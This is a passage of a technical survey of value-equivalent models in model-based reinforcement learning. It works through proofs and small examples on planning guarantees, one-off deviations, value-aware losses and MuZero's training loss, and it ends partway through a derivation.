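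### Enough for optimal planning

If a model gives the right values for all policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment (Proposition 4). Matching the values of the deterministic policies is enough (Corollary 1), and the machine has four of these.

| Policy | Value when working | Value when worn |
|---|---|---|
| Always run | 6 | 2 |
| Repair only when worn | 6.4 | 3.2 |
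| Repair only when working | 0 | 2 |
| Always repair | 0 | 0 |

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a model matches every row of such a table, but its best deterministic policy is not the true best. The true best policy then has a higher true value in some state. Since the model has the same values, that policy also does better in the model, so the model's supposed best policy is not its best. The proof can leave out random policies because a finite problem of this kind always has an optimal deterministic policy. Grimm and colleagues also argue that, without further information, no larger class of this type guarantees optimal planning.

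The guarantee covers only expected return. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) gives an example with one state and two actions. Action $a$ always yields a return of 0. Action $b$, taken forever with a discount factor of ½, yields a return uniformly distributed between −2 and 2. A model in which $b$ also yields exactly 0 has the right value for every policy, because every policy's expected return is 0. An agent that dislikes variance should always choose $a$, but in the model both actions have the same return, so it has no reason to prefer $a$.

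Kastner and colleagues prove that this limit is general. If planning in a proper value-equivalent model always gives the right policy for an objective, that objective must be an increasing function of the expected return. They also show that for agents that give little weight to the best outcomes, planning in such a model causes a loss from every starting state in some environments.

### Errors that only random policies reveal

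Matching every deterministic policy doesn't imply matching every policy (Proposition 5). Grimm and colleagues illustrate this with three states in a row, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. Action L moves the agent one state left and R moves it one state right, except that L in state 1 and R in state 3 leave it where it is. L gives a reward of 1 in states 1 and 2 and 0 in state 3. R always gives a reward of 0.

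The model matches the environment except for action R in state 2. In the environment, R always leads to state 3, but in the model it does so half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in state 2.

A deterministic policy that takes L in state 2 never encounters the difference. One that takes R there can never return to state 1 from state 2 or 3, and it never takes the rewarded action in state 2. States 2 and 3 therefore both have value 0, however the agent divides its time between them. So the model gives the correct values for all eight deterministic policies.

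A policy that chooses at random sometimes goes right from state 2 and sometimes left, so time lost in state 3 now lowers the policy's value. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an even mixture of L and R, state 2 is worth about 3.45 in the environment and 4.08 in the model.

### What a match implies about one-off deviations

The following derivation, which is not in the 2021 paper, shows what matching all deterministic policies implies for a single changed action.

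If an agent switches permanently from one deterministic policy to another, the model predicts the gain or loss correctly because it has the right value for both policies.

For a one-off deviation, take a deterministic policy $\pi$, a state $s$ and an action $a$ that $\pi$ doesn't take there. The advantage of the deviation is the value of taking $a$ once and then returning to $\pi$, minus the value of just following $\pi$:

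$$A_\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v_\pi(s') - v_\pi(s).$$

Let $\pi'$ be the policy that takes $a$ every time it reaches $s$ and otherwise agrees with $\pi$. An agent that follows $\pi'$ gains one advantage at each visit to $s$, discounted by how late the visit comes. The total gain is therefore

$$v_{\pi'}(s) - v_\pi(s) = N \cdot A_\pi(s,a),$$

where $N$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s$ under $\pi'$, starting in $s$ and counting the start as 1. This is a version of the policy improvement theorem, the standard result that an action that helps once also helps as a lasting change.

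The same equation holds inside the model, with its own number of visits $\tilde N$ and its own advantage $\tilde A$. Both $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are deterministic, so the left-hand side is the same in the model as in the environment. Hence

$$\tilde N \cdot \tilde A_\pi(s,a) = N \cdot A_\pi(s,a).$$

The number of visits is at least 1, so the two advantages must have the same sign or both be zero. A model that matches the values of all deterministic policies is therefore always right about whether a one-off deviation helps, hurts or changes nothing. It can be wrong about the size of the effect, because only the product of the advantage and the number of visits has to be right.

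The number of visits is also at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which limits the error. With a discount factor of 0.9, the model's advantage can be at most ten times too large or too small. With MuZero's discount factor of 0.997 on Atari, the limit is much looser, a factor of about 333.

*From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) states in one of its proofs that a policy is optimal exactly when no action has a positive advantage over it, so the correct signs of the advantages are enough to recognise an optimal policy. Correct signs also extend Corollary 1, whose proof treats deterministic optimal policies, to random ones. A random policy is optimal if it mixes only actions with zero advantage over an optimal deterministic policy, and a model with the correct signs has the right set of these actions.

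### A deviation with the wrong size

A small example shows how large the error can be. The agent has a choice in only one state, and the discount factor is 0.9. Action $b$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. In the environment, action $a$ gives a reward of 1.1 and then returns the agent to the same state with probability ½, and otherwise ends the episode. In the model, $a$ gives a reward of 2 and always ends the episode.

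| Behaviour | Value in the environment | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always $b$ | 1 | 1 |
| Always $a$ | 2 | 2 |
| $a$ once, then $b$ | 1.55 | 2 |
| $a$ or $b$ with probability ½ each | about 1.35 | 1.5 |

The first two rows show the only deterministic policies, and the model gives the correct value for both. In the environment, the value $v$ of "always $a$" satisfies $v$ = 1.1 + 0.9·½·$v$, so $v$ = 2.

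Taking $a$ once and then $b$ is worth 1.1 + 0.9·½·1 = 1.55 in the environment. In the model, it is worth the full 2 because the first $a$ ends the episode. The advantage of $a$ over always taking $b$ is therefore 0.55 in the environment and 1 in the model. An agent that always takes $a$ makes about 1.82 discounted visits to the state in the environment and one in the model, so the advantage times the number of visits is 1 in both.

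No deterministic policy takes $a$ on the first visit to a state and $b$ on the second, so the definition places no constraint on this sequence. The problem would disappear if the state included a count of the steps taken so far and the model kept this count correctly. The agent could then never return to the same state, so the number of visits would be 1 in both the environment and the model, and the model would get every one-off deviation exactly right.

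### Requirements that would catch the error

If the model also had to predict each step's reward correctly, it could not assign a reward of 2 to $a$. The reward would be fixed at 1.1, and "always $a$" would be worth 2 only if the probability of returning were ½, so this requirement would determine the whole model.

In the three-state example of Grimm and colleagues, the model's rewards are correct, but it still understates the loss from a single deviation. Suppose the agent normally takes L in every state, and the discount factor is 0.9. State 2 is then worth 10. Taking R once from state 2 and then returning to L is worth 8.1 in the environment, because the agent has to spend a step walking back. In the model it is worth 8.55, because the agent stays in state 2 half the time. The deviation lowers the value in both, but by 1.45 in the model instead of 1.9. If the agent switches permanently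 to R in state 2, the value of that state falls from 10 to 0 in both the model and the environment.

Matching the values of random policies as well is still not sufficient. In another model of the example with $a$ and $b$, $b$ gives a reward of 0.55 and returns to the same state with probability 0.5, while $a$ gives 0.605 and returns with probability 0.775. Always taking $b$ is again worth 1, always taking $a$ is worth 2, and the even mixture is worth about 1.35. These values are all correct, as are those of every other mixture. But taking $a$ once and then $b$ is worth 0.605 + 0.9·0.775·1 ≈ 1.30 instead of 1.55. Everything happens more slowly in this model and each step gives less reward, and these two changes cancel only if the agent sticks to one policy.

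The stricter requirement mentioned earlier, order-one equivalence for all deterministic policies and all their value functions, does catch these errors. Taking $a$ once and then following $\pi$ amounts to one Bellman update with $\pi'$, applied to the value function of $\pi$. Proper value equivalence constrains that update only when it is applied to the value function of $\pi'$, while the stricter requirement also covers the value function of $\pi$. It therefore determines how much every one-off deviation from a deterministic policy changes the value.

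Even that may not determine the transitions. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) consider the action values of every policy, which include the result of every one-off deviation. They prove that for any number of states from four up, there are environments whose transitions cannot be determined from these values, even if the values are known for every discount factor. This holds for any single reward function. Their example uses absorbing states, which the agent can never leave and where its choices make no difference. They note that in a simpler case, a maze where the only reward is at the exit, action values show whether a move brings the agent closer to the exit, but not which of several equally distant squares it leads to.

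### When nothing is left free

Each example so far had a state where the agent's choice made no difference, at least under the policies that mattered. The end of an episode is one such state. In the three-state example, an agent that always takes R in state 2 gets nothing from then on, whatever it does in state 3.

The machine has no such state, and for the machine, matching the four deterministic policies leaves nothing free. Take the repair of a worn machine. Let $r$ be the model's reward for it and $p$ the model's chance that it works. Two policies repair a worn machine. "Always repair" has the values 0 and 0, so the test from Proposition 2 becomes $r$ + 0 = 0. "Repair only when worn" has the values 6.4 and 3.2, which gives

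$$r + \tfrac12\bigl(6.4\,p + 3.2\,(1-p)\bigr) = 3.2.$$

With $r = 0$, this holds only for $p = 1$, the true value. The same calculation determines the model for the other three combinations of state and action. The model is then right about every one-off deviation, random policy and sequence of actions, although the definition covers only four lasting policies.

The argument extends to any finite environment. Suppose a policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and we change what it does in some other state $s'$ so that the value of $s'$ changes. The value of $s$ changes too, by an amount that depends on how likely the agent is to get from $s$ to $s'$ and how long it takes. A model that has all the values right must reproduce this change, which gives one equation for the transition probabilities of $a$ in $s$. If there are $n$ states and the choice of action affects the value in each of the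 others, there are $n - 1$ such equations, and they are independent. Together with the rule that probabilities add up to 1, they determine all $n$ transition probabilities. The reward then follows from the value of $s$.

The true environment is therefore the only proper value-equivalent model if $\Pi$ meets two conditions. First, for every state and action, $\Pi$ must contain a policy that takes that action in that state and under which the choice of action matters in every other state. Second, $\Pi$ must contain the policies that result from changing a single choice, as the set of all deterministic policies does. Grimm and colleagues are right that there can be several proper value-equivalent models even when $\Pi$ contains all policies, but this requires special structure.

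### The Four Rooms experiments

Grimm and colleagues studied trained models in a version of Four Rooms with 104 states. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise, and entering the upper-right square gives a reward of 1. There are $4^{104}$ deterministic policies, about $4 \times 10^{62}$, so they trained on samples of them.

They created 100,000 pairs, each with a random policy and a random function. About half of the policies were deterministic. For each of six orders (1, 30, 40, 50, 60 and the limit), they started 120 models from random tables of rewards and transitions, trained each for 500,000 steps, and plotted the results in two dimensions. As the order rose, the final models differed more from one another, and the set of models that gave good plans grew.

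Grimm and colleagues then picked one of the models trained for proper value equivalence and ran the environment's optimal policy in it 5,000 times. The agent often moved diagonally, which the environment doesn't allow. They comment that the differences must "balance out", because the model has the same values as the environment under any policy.

A single policy leaves plenty of room for such balancing. If a diagonal move takes the agent closer to the goal than it should, a lower reward can make up for it, or a chance of landing further away. When the model must match the values of all policies, the argument about independent equations applies. Four Rooms, as the paper describes it, meets the condition because the random slips connect every square to the reward, and for any square it is easy to find a policy under which the neighbouring squares differ in value. An exact match for all policies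 would therefore rule out diagonal moves, so the pictured model, which includes such moves, must be slightly wrong about some values. The paper doesn't report how large its remaining errors were.

A model can probably make large errors in movement here with only small errors in value. A randomly drawn policy seldom reaches the reward, so neighbouring squares have nearly the same value under it, and confusing them adds little to the training loss. Each finite-order class is contained in the limiting one, so in Four Rooms all six contain only the true environment. The growing spread in the plots therefore shows how much models can differ when they nearly meet the requirement. Proposition 1 would not imply the whole trend anyway, because among the finite orders it only compares 1 with the others and 30 with 60.

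Near matches matter more to a designer, since no training run reaches an exact one. But they support weaker conclusions about action counterfactuals, because the result about signs assumes that the values match exactly. If each value can be off by a small amount, the model can get the sign wrong for any deviation whose lasting effect is smaller than those errors.

A last experiment compared training on deterministic policies with training on stochastic ones, for models of limited capacity. The researchers ran policy iteration, which repeatedly improves a policy until it is optimal, and stored 1,000 of the policies it produced. They made 100 variants of each by changing it in 10% of the states, either to randomly chosen fixed actions or to an even mixture of all four actions. They trained models with transition matrices of rank 20 to 104 on these variants. As the rank fell, the models trained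 on deterministic variants gave better plans than those trained on stochastic ones.

Grimm and colleagues attribute this to the larger class of models that match deterministic policies. In this environment, exact matching would leave little or no difference between the two classes, so the cause may be simpler. The planner searches for a deterministic policy, and a model with too little capacity to get everything right does better if its training focuses on the kind of policies the planner will compare.

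## Which errors about actions change the choice

A planner can choose well even when its model is badly wrong about an action. Suppose an agent has three actions whose true values are 10, 8 and 3. If the model's estimates are 10, −100 and 3, the estimate for the second action is off by 108, but the planner still picks the first action and loses nothing. If the estimates are 10, 11 and 3, the error is only 3, but the planner picks the second action and loses 2 in value.

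Proper value equivalence for all deterministic policies is much stricter than necessary for a good choice, because the model must have the right value even for policies that no sensible agent would follow. A weaker requirement is enough, but an agent can check it only if it already knows the best policy.

### Inside a search, the best value has to be right

At the root of a search, the agent only needs the best action to rank first. Deeper in the tree, the size of the highest value also matters, because the search passes that value up a level and compares it with the values of other branches.

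Suppose that going left takes the agent to a position with three actions worth 10, 8 and 3, while going right is worth 9, with no discounting or reward on the way. The planner values going left by the highest value the model gives to those three actions. A model that values them at 5, 4 and 1 ranks them correctly, but the planner then values going left at only 5, so it goes right and loses 1. If going right is worth 11 instead, a model with the values 12, 8 and 3 also ranks the actions correctly, but the planner wrongly goes left. With the values 10, −100 and 3, the planner chooses correctly in both cases, because the highest value is still the correct 10.

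MuZero's search passes the average value of its simulations up the tree instead of the best value, so pessimism can still do some harm. Suppose ten simulations go through the position on the left, nine to the action worth 10 and one to the action the model values at −100. The average is −1, but it would be 9.8 if the model gave the second action its correct value of 8. The error shrinks as the search concentrates on the better action, but MuZero ran only 50 simulations per move on Atari.

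When a planner picks the action with the highest estimated value, random errors make that estimate too high on average. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 8, and the model's estimate of each is independently 3 too high or 3 too low, with equal probability. In the four possible cases, the higher estimate is 13, 13, 11 and 7, which averages 11 although the better action is worth only 10. In the case that gives 11, the planner picks the wrong action.

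### A one-sided condition

The following condition is not in the 2021 paper on proper value equivalence, but it follows from the definitions there. Let $\pi_*$ be one optimal deterministic policy of the environment and $v_*$ its value function. As before, $\tilde B_{v_*}(s,a)$ is the model's one-step value, here computed with $v_*$. Suppose that

1. the model gives $\pi_*$ the right value in every state, so $\tilde v_{\pi_*} = v_*$;
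2. the model rates every suboptimal action below the optimum, so $\tilde B_{v_*}(s,a) < v_*(s)$ whenever $a$ is suboptimal in $s$.

If several actions tie for best in the environment, the model must also assign none of them a value above $v_*(s)$. Then every policy that is optimal in the model is optimal in the environment.

To prove this, note that the first requirement makes the one-step value of $\pi_*$'s own action exactly $v_*(s)$ in every state. No other action has a higher one, so

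$$\max_a \tilde B_{v_*}(s,a) = v_*(s) \qquad \text{for every } s.$$

This is the model's Bellman optimality equation. With a discount factor below 1, its only solution is the model's optimal value function, so that function is $v_*$. An optimal policy of the model can only use actions whose one-step value in the model reaches $v_*(s)$, and the second requirement excludes every suboptimal action. The policy therefore uses only actions that are optimal in the environment, so it is optimal there too.

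In the machine example, the best policy repairs the machine only when it is worn. The model must get this policy's values right, which are 6.4 for an unworn machine and 3.2 for a worn one. A needless repair is worth 3.2, and the model may give it any value below 6.4. Running a worn machine once is worth 1 + ½·3.2 = 2.6, and any value below 3.2 will do. A model in which running a worn machine costs the owner 1,000 still leads to the right decisions. But if the owner earns 2 for running it in the model instead of 1, the one-step value becomes 3.6 and the owner never repairs the machine.

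When the environment has only one optimal policy and the model values it correctly, the second requirement cannot be relaxed. If the model assigns a suboptimal action a higher value than the optimal one, $\pi_*$ is not optimal in the model, so the planner returns a different policy, which must be worse in the environment. If the two values are equal, the planner may pick either action.

The first requirement is stronger than necessary. A model that doubles every reward gets every nonzero value wrong but still leads to the right choices, because doubling doesn't change how policies rank.

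Every model that matches all deterministic policies meets this condition, because it has the right sign for the gain or loss from any one-off deviation. The converse is false, since the model in which running a worn machine costs 1,000 meets the condition but is badly wrong about the policy of always running it.

### Why a learner needs more than this

In 2021, Grimm and colleagues argued that the class of models matching the values of all deterministic policies is the largest value-equivalence class that guarantees optimal planning, unless the designer knows more about the environment or the agent. If we remove one policy from the set, a model may have the wrong value for it. That policy may be the only optimal one, and if the model's value for it is too low, the planner will return a worse policy.

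For the machine, we can remove each of the four deterministic policies in turn.

| Policy removed | What a model can now get wrong | Result of planning |
|---|---|---|
| Repair only when worn | Repairs of a worn machine always fail | The owner never repairs |
| Always run | Running a worn machine earns 2 and restores it | The owner never repairs |
| Repair only when working | Some details, but no suboptimal action looks best | Optimal |
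| Always repair | Some details, but no suboptimal action looks best | Optimal |

The first row is the case Grimm and colleagues describe. The model with failing repairs gives the right values for the other three policies because none of them relies on a repair to restore a worn machine. In the second row, the removed policy is bad, but removing it still does harm because the model can then assign it too high a value.

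The last two rows show that the full set is larger than necessary for this machine. Someone who knew the true values could safely leave out either of those policies, but not both. With both left out, no remaining policy repairs a working machine, so the model could predict any reward for that repair.

The one-sided condition admits more models than the class that Grimm and colleagues call the largest. This does not contradict their claim, which is about classes defined by matching the values of a set of policies. Someone has to choose that set before knowing which policy is best, whereas the one-sided condition is defined using the values of an optimal policy. An agent that could check the condition would already know what to do, so it would have little reason to plan.

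A learner that doesn't know which action is best can't tell harmless pessimism about a bad action from harmful pessimism about the best one. Experience is more likely to correct optimism, because an agent tries the actions it overrates and avoids those it underrates. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) describes a family of algorithms that start with deliberately high estimates for every action. An agent that acts on these estimates tries each action often enough for the excess to disappear. An owner who thinks that running a worn machine pays 2 will run it, receive 1 and correct the model. An owner who thinks that repairs fail will never order one and never find out. Optimism is therefore often the more useful error during learning, provided that the agent can tolerate the mistakes, even though it is the more dangerous error in a finished model.

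### Value-aware model learning

A learner that doesn't know the optimal values can fit its model to the values it is currently using on the way to them. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a loss for a planner that computes optimal values by repeated Bellman updates, taking the best action at each next state. For a state $s$, an action $a$ and a function $V$ that gives each state a value, the loss is

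$$\Bigl|\sum_{s'} \bigl(p(s'\mid s,a) - \tilde p(s'\mid s,a)\bigr)\,V(s')\Bigr|^2,$$

averaged over the states and actions in the data. It treats the rewards as known. Because it scores each action separately, it would catch a model that swaps two actions.

The right $V$ is unknown, so for each state and action the 2017 method uses the worst case, the $V$ that makes the error largest among all the value functions the planner could represent. This gives protection whatever the values turn out to be, but the resulting optimisation is hard to solve in general.

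*Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (Farahmand, 2018) replaced the worst case with the planner's successive value estimates. The method fits a model to the current $V$, uses it for one update, and fits the next model to the updated $V$. For the machine, the first estimates are the best immediate rewards, 4 when it is working and 1 when it is worn. For the next update, the model only has to predict the correct average of these estimates after each action. The update gives 1 + ½·1 = 1.5 for running a worn machine and 0 + ½·4 = 2 for repairing it, so repair already has the higher value. The best values are now 5.25 for a working machine and 2 for a worn one, and the next model has to fit those.

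Both methods square the error in their loss, so they penalise a model as much for underrating a terrible action as for overrating it by the same amount. A network of limited size may therefore use capacity on actions that the planner would reject anyway. A loss that penalised only the overrating of terrible actions would need a reliable judgement about which actions are terrible.

Farahmand also proved a bound on how much errors in the model can harm the final policy. With unlimited data, one round of fitting does as well as the best model in the class. Over all rounds, the bound on the expected loss multiplies the largest error by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 19,800 for a discount factor of 0.99. It also multiplies by a factor that measures the difference between the data and the states and actions that some sequence of policies could reach. If such a sequence can reach a part of the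 environment that the data do not cover at all, this factor is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

*Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, examines why value-aware losses had not improved performance in practice, despite the theory behind them. Their loss returns to predicting the next state, but weights each error by how steeply the current value function changes in the direction of the error. An error in a feature that barely affects value therefore adds little to the loss, while even a small error can add a lot where the value function is steep.

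### How much an approximate match can cost

Exact matches are out of reach for a trained network. In their 2022 paper, Grimm and colleagues therefore replaced the equalities of value equivalence with tolerances. A model is approximately value equivalent of order $k$, with tolerance $\epsilon$, if

$$\bigl|\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi^k v(s) - \mathcal T_\pi^k v(s)\bigr| \le \epsilon$$

for every state, every policy in $\Pi$ and every function in $\mathcal V$. The approximate version of proper value equivalence similarly allows each policy's value to be off by at most $\epsilon$.

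If the model's values are within $\epsilon$ for all policies, an agent that plans with it loses at most $2\epsilon$ in any state. The proof shows which errors cause the loss. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that the planner picks. In every state,

$$v_* - v_{\hat\pi} = (v_* - \tilde v_{\pi_*}) + (\tilde v_{\pi_*} - \tilde v_{\hat\pi}) + (\tilde v_{\hat\pi} - v_{\hat\pi}).$$

The middle term is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the model. So the loss is at most the amount by which the model underestimates the value of the truly best policy plus the amount by which it overestimates the value of $\hat\pi$. Each of these errors is at most $\epsilon$. Underestimates of any other policy's value don't appear in the formula.

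An error in a single update can grow into a larger error in value. If $\mathcal V$ includes the policies' value functions, an error of at most $\epsilon$ after $k$ updates means an error of at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma^k)$ in the values. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, this bound is $10\epsilon$ for one update and about $1.5\epsilon$ for ten.

The value functions used in training are also estimates. If they are off by at most $\delta$, Grimm and colleagues bound the loss by

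$$\frac{2(\epsilon + 2\gamma^k\delta)}{1-\gamma^k}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this gives 3.8 for one update and about 0.24 for ten. Discounting shrinks the influence of a wrong final estimate as the number of updates grows. However, the comparison overstates the advantage of long training targets because it assumes that the model fits ten updates as accurately as one.

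When $\mathcal V$ is an arbitrary set of functions, the general bound adds a term for the distance between the environment's value functions and the nearest combination of functions in $\mathcal V$. Adding functions to $\mathcal V$ reduces this distance, but it also increases $\epsilon$ if the model lacks the capacity to fit them all.

Grimm and colleagues looked for this trade-off in the Four Rooms grid. They limited the rank of the transition matrices to between 1 and 101 and trained models on 1 to 19 functions, each of which gave every state a random number between −10 and 10. They then planned with each model and averaged the value of the resulting policy over all states and ten runs. For some low-rank models, training on fewer functions led to better planning. The paper gives the results only as a colour chart, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. The experiment supports fitting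 fewer functions when capacity is limited, but because the functions were random, it doesn't show which ones to keep.

### Judging a model by the optimum of each candidate world

Arumugam and Van Roy partly avoid the problem that the real environment's optimal values are unknown. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over the environments it might be in, and can compute the optimal values for any of them.

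Value-equivalent sampling works in episodes of $H$ steps. Before each episode, the agent finds the way to simplify its candidate models that keeps the least information while holding the expected squared error in the Bellman updates below a chosen limit $D$. It then draws one candidate at random according to its beliefs, simplifies it, and follows the optimal policy for the simplified version. After the episode, it updates its beliefs based on what happened.

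A tolerance for error could help in an environment made of many separate games played at once with the same actions, where the $n$th game gives a reward of at most $1/n$ per step. An agent that tries to learn this environment exactly keeps studying every game. With a tolerance, it can ignore the later games, whose rewards hardly matter.

Arumugam and Van Roy bound the expected total loss over $K$ episodes by

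$$\sqrt{\bar\Gamma\, K\, \mathcal R(D)} + 2KH\sqrt{D}.$$

$\mathcal R(D)$ is the amount of information the agent must acquire about the environment, and $\bar\Gamma$ limits how much reward it gives up for each unit of information. The bound's first term grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so it shrinks per episode. The second term is the reward lost by simplifying, which is at most $2H\sqrt D$ per episode and persists however many episodes the agent runs.

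Their less demanding variant scores a simplified model only on the optimal action values, where each value is the return from taking an action once and acting optimally afterwards. A model that gets these values right is right about every one-off deviation from the optimal policy, but it can be wrong about lasting changes. This is still stricter than the one-sided condition, because the model must get the values of bad actions right, not just keep them low. With no tolerance for error, the bound for a finite environment falls from a multiple of $|\mathcal S|\sqrt{\bar\Gamma|\mathcal A|K}$ to a multiple of $\sqrt{\bar\Gamma|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|KH}$. For 400 states and episodes of 25 steps, this makes the bound four times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms.

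The authors also invert the bound to find the smallest error achievable by an agent that can hold only a fixed number of bits. These results are theoretical. They assume that $\bar\Gamma$ exists, a question left to later work, and how to run the method in a large environment is an open problem.

### An experiment with equal errors in different places

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested directly whether the location of a model's errors matters more than their size. Their world is an 8×8 grid divided by a wall with one door, and the agent has 60 steps to fetch a key, open the door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter for the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent carries the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe colours and moving distractors that affect nothing.

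The researchers built 48 models by adding random noise to the true next state, with separate noise levels for the relevant and the irrelevant numbers. They ran the same planner with each model. It tried all 256 sequences of four actions, looked up the exact optimal value of each predicted end state, took the first action of the best sequence and planned again. The researchers compared the total prediction error over ten steps with the error on the relevant numbers alone, which they call decision-relevant prediction error.

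| Noise added to the model | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Moderate, irrelevant numbers only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Mostly on relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Very strong, irrelevant numbers only | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |

Across the 48 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.32 with total error and −0.98 with decision-relevant error. A correlation of −1 would mean that a larger error always goes with less success. Adding seven trained networks changed the correlations to −0.25 and −0.84. The squared difference between the optimal values of the predicted and true states, a measure closer to value equivalence, also had a correlation of −0.98 with success on the 48 models.

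Part of this result holds by construction, because the planner never uses the irrelevant numbers and so errors in them can't affect it. Wang and colleagues accept that the general point is true by definition. The results are more informative about how errors on relevant features lead to bad choices. Noise of up to a tenth of a grid cell had no effect on success, because the planner rounds positions to the nearest cell. Success fell to 85% at a fifth of a cell and 46% at three tenths. Deeper search made relevant noise more harmful. The researchers attribute this to noise accumulating over the imagined steps. Taking a maximum also tends to favour overrated outcomes, which probably adds to the effect.

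Which errors are harmless also depends on the task. In a second version of the task, one colour showed which of two goals was safe, and the other goal became a hazard. A model with noise on that colour succeeded 97% of the time in the original task and 82% in the new one. A model with the same noise on a different, still irrelevant colour stayed at 97%, although its total error was slightly higher.

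Neither measure did well on the harder test of ranking the seven trained networks. Both correlated positively with success (+0.43), when lower error should go with more success, though seven networks are too few to conclude much from that. The network with the lowest decision-relevant error, 0.011, had been trained without the irrelevant numbers and succeeded only 4% of the time. Wang and colleagues explain that its imagined states drifted away from anything in its training data. The best network succeeded 79% of the time, and its training gave extra weight to the moments when the agent picks up the key or opens the door.

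An average can hide the error that matters, as it did for another network, not among the seven, that was trained on 12,000 random moves. Random play rarely picks up the key, so the network never learned the effect of picking it up. After a pickup, it predicted 0.19 for the variable that represents carrying the key, below the 0.5 needed to open the door. Its average error on that variable was 0.070, lower than the 0.080 of a network that could do the task. But every plan that led through the door looked worthless, and the agent never reached the goal. The one-sided condition rules out this pessimism about the best policy, but the error barely changes an average taken over mostly irrelevant moments.

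Measuring decision-relevant error also requires knowing which numbers are relevant. Wang and colleagues computed relevance from the exact optimal value function, and a list of the six relevant numbers worked equally well. Adding one irrelevant colour to the list weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45. When they estimated relevance from a learned model, about 40% of the weight fell on irrelevant numbers, and the measure predicted success no better than total error did.

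## What MuZero's training loss fixes and what it leaves free

Most of the methods described so far need information that an agent in a new environment lacks, such as the values of many policies or a list of the relevant features. MuZero instead trains on records of its own play, which contain the actions it took, the rewards that followed and the results of its searches.

### The loss, term by term

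For each training example, MuZero picks a moment $t$ in a recorded game, computes the hidden state and applies the dynamics function to the next $K$ recorded actions ($K = 5$ for Schrittwieser and colleagues). The loss adds up the errors at every step:

$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Bigl[\ell^r(u_{t+k},\, r^k) + \ell^v(y_{t+k},\, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k},\, \mathbf p^k)\Bigr] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

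Here $r^k$, $v^k$ and $\mathbf p^k$ are the model's predictions after $k$ recorded actions, and $u_{t+k}$, $y_{t+k}$ and $\pi_{t+k}$ are their targets. In board games, the reward and value errors are squared differences.

The reward target is the reward the agent received for the $k$th action. At $k = 0$ there is no action, so there is no reward to predict. This term trains the model to predict the reward that the last of these $k$ actions would bring if the agent took all of them from here. With a squared error, the best prediction is the average reward over all recorded cases with the same observations and the same $k$ actions.

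On Atari, the value target combines the next $n$ real rewards with $\nu$, the value that the search computed $n$ steps later:

$$y_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

In board games, the target is the final result. Either way, the rewards depend on the agent's own later moves. The term therefore trains the model to predict what would follow if the agent took these $k$ actions and then kept behaving as it does now. This can differ from what would follow if the agent acted optimally after those $k$ actions.

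Suppose the machine's owner nearly always runs it but once repaired it when it was worn. In the record, the repair has a reward of 0 and the working machine that followed has a value of about 6, so the model's value for the repair is 0 + ½·6 = 3. This is less than the 3.2 an owner would get by acting optimally from then on, but still more than the value of another day of running, which is 2. Once the owner repairs worn machines regularly, new records raise the values towards 6.4 for the working machine and 3.2 for the repair. MuZero improves by repeating this cycle, and each round only requires correct predictions about short deviations from the current policy.

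The policy target is the share of visits that the search gave to each action at the real position $k$ steps later. It describes the agent's own choices, so it doesn't directly train a prediction about the environment, but it does affect the hidden state. Suppose a player stands at a fork with the exit one step to the left or one step to the right. Both positions have the same value, but the search visits opposite moves most, so the hidden state has to record where the exit is.

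The last term penalises large network weights $\theta$. It does not depend on the environment, but it influences which of many equally accurate models training produces.

### A bound on the error in proper value equivalence

In 2021, Grimm and colleagues connected this loss to proper value equivalence. A proper value-equivalent model leaves the behaviour policy's true value function $v_\pi$ unchanged after any number of updates. They showed that a simplified MuZero loss limits how much $K$ updates with the model can change it. The simplified loss has no policy term or weight penalty:

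$$\ell^\mu = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Bigl[(y_{t+k} - v^k)^2 + (u_{t+k+1} - \tilde r^k)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $\tilde r^k$ is a reward predicted from the $k$th hidden state alone, before the model receives the action that produces the reward. Below, $P_\pi^k f$ is the expected value of a function $f$ after following $\pi$ for $k$ steps, $r_\pi$ is the expected one-step reward, and a tilde marks the model's version. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ measures the size of an error as its root mean square over states, weighted by how often $\pi$ visits them.

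1. For each starting state, take the average of every target and every prediction. The value targets average to $P_\pi^k\mathcal T_\pi^n v$, where $v$ is the network's value function, and the value predictions average to $\tilde P_\pi^k v$. The rewards average to $P_\pi^k r_\pi$ and $\tilde P_\pi^k \tilde r_\pi$.
2. The mean of a squared error is never less than the square of the mean error. Using the averages from step 1 can therefore only lower the loss.
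3. Drop all the value errors except the first and the last, which lowers it further. This leaves
$$\mathbb E[\ell^\mu] \ge \lVert \mathcal T_\pi^n v - v\rVert^2 + \lVert P_\pi^K\mathcal T_\pi^n v - \tilde P_\pi^K v\rVert^2 + \sum_{k=0}^{K}\lVert P_\pi^k r_\pi - \tilde P_\pi^k\tilde r_\pi\rVert^2.$$
4. Split the change in $v_\pi$ into parts. Because each update shrinks earlier errors by the factor $\gamma$,
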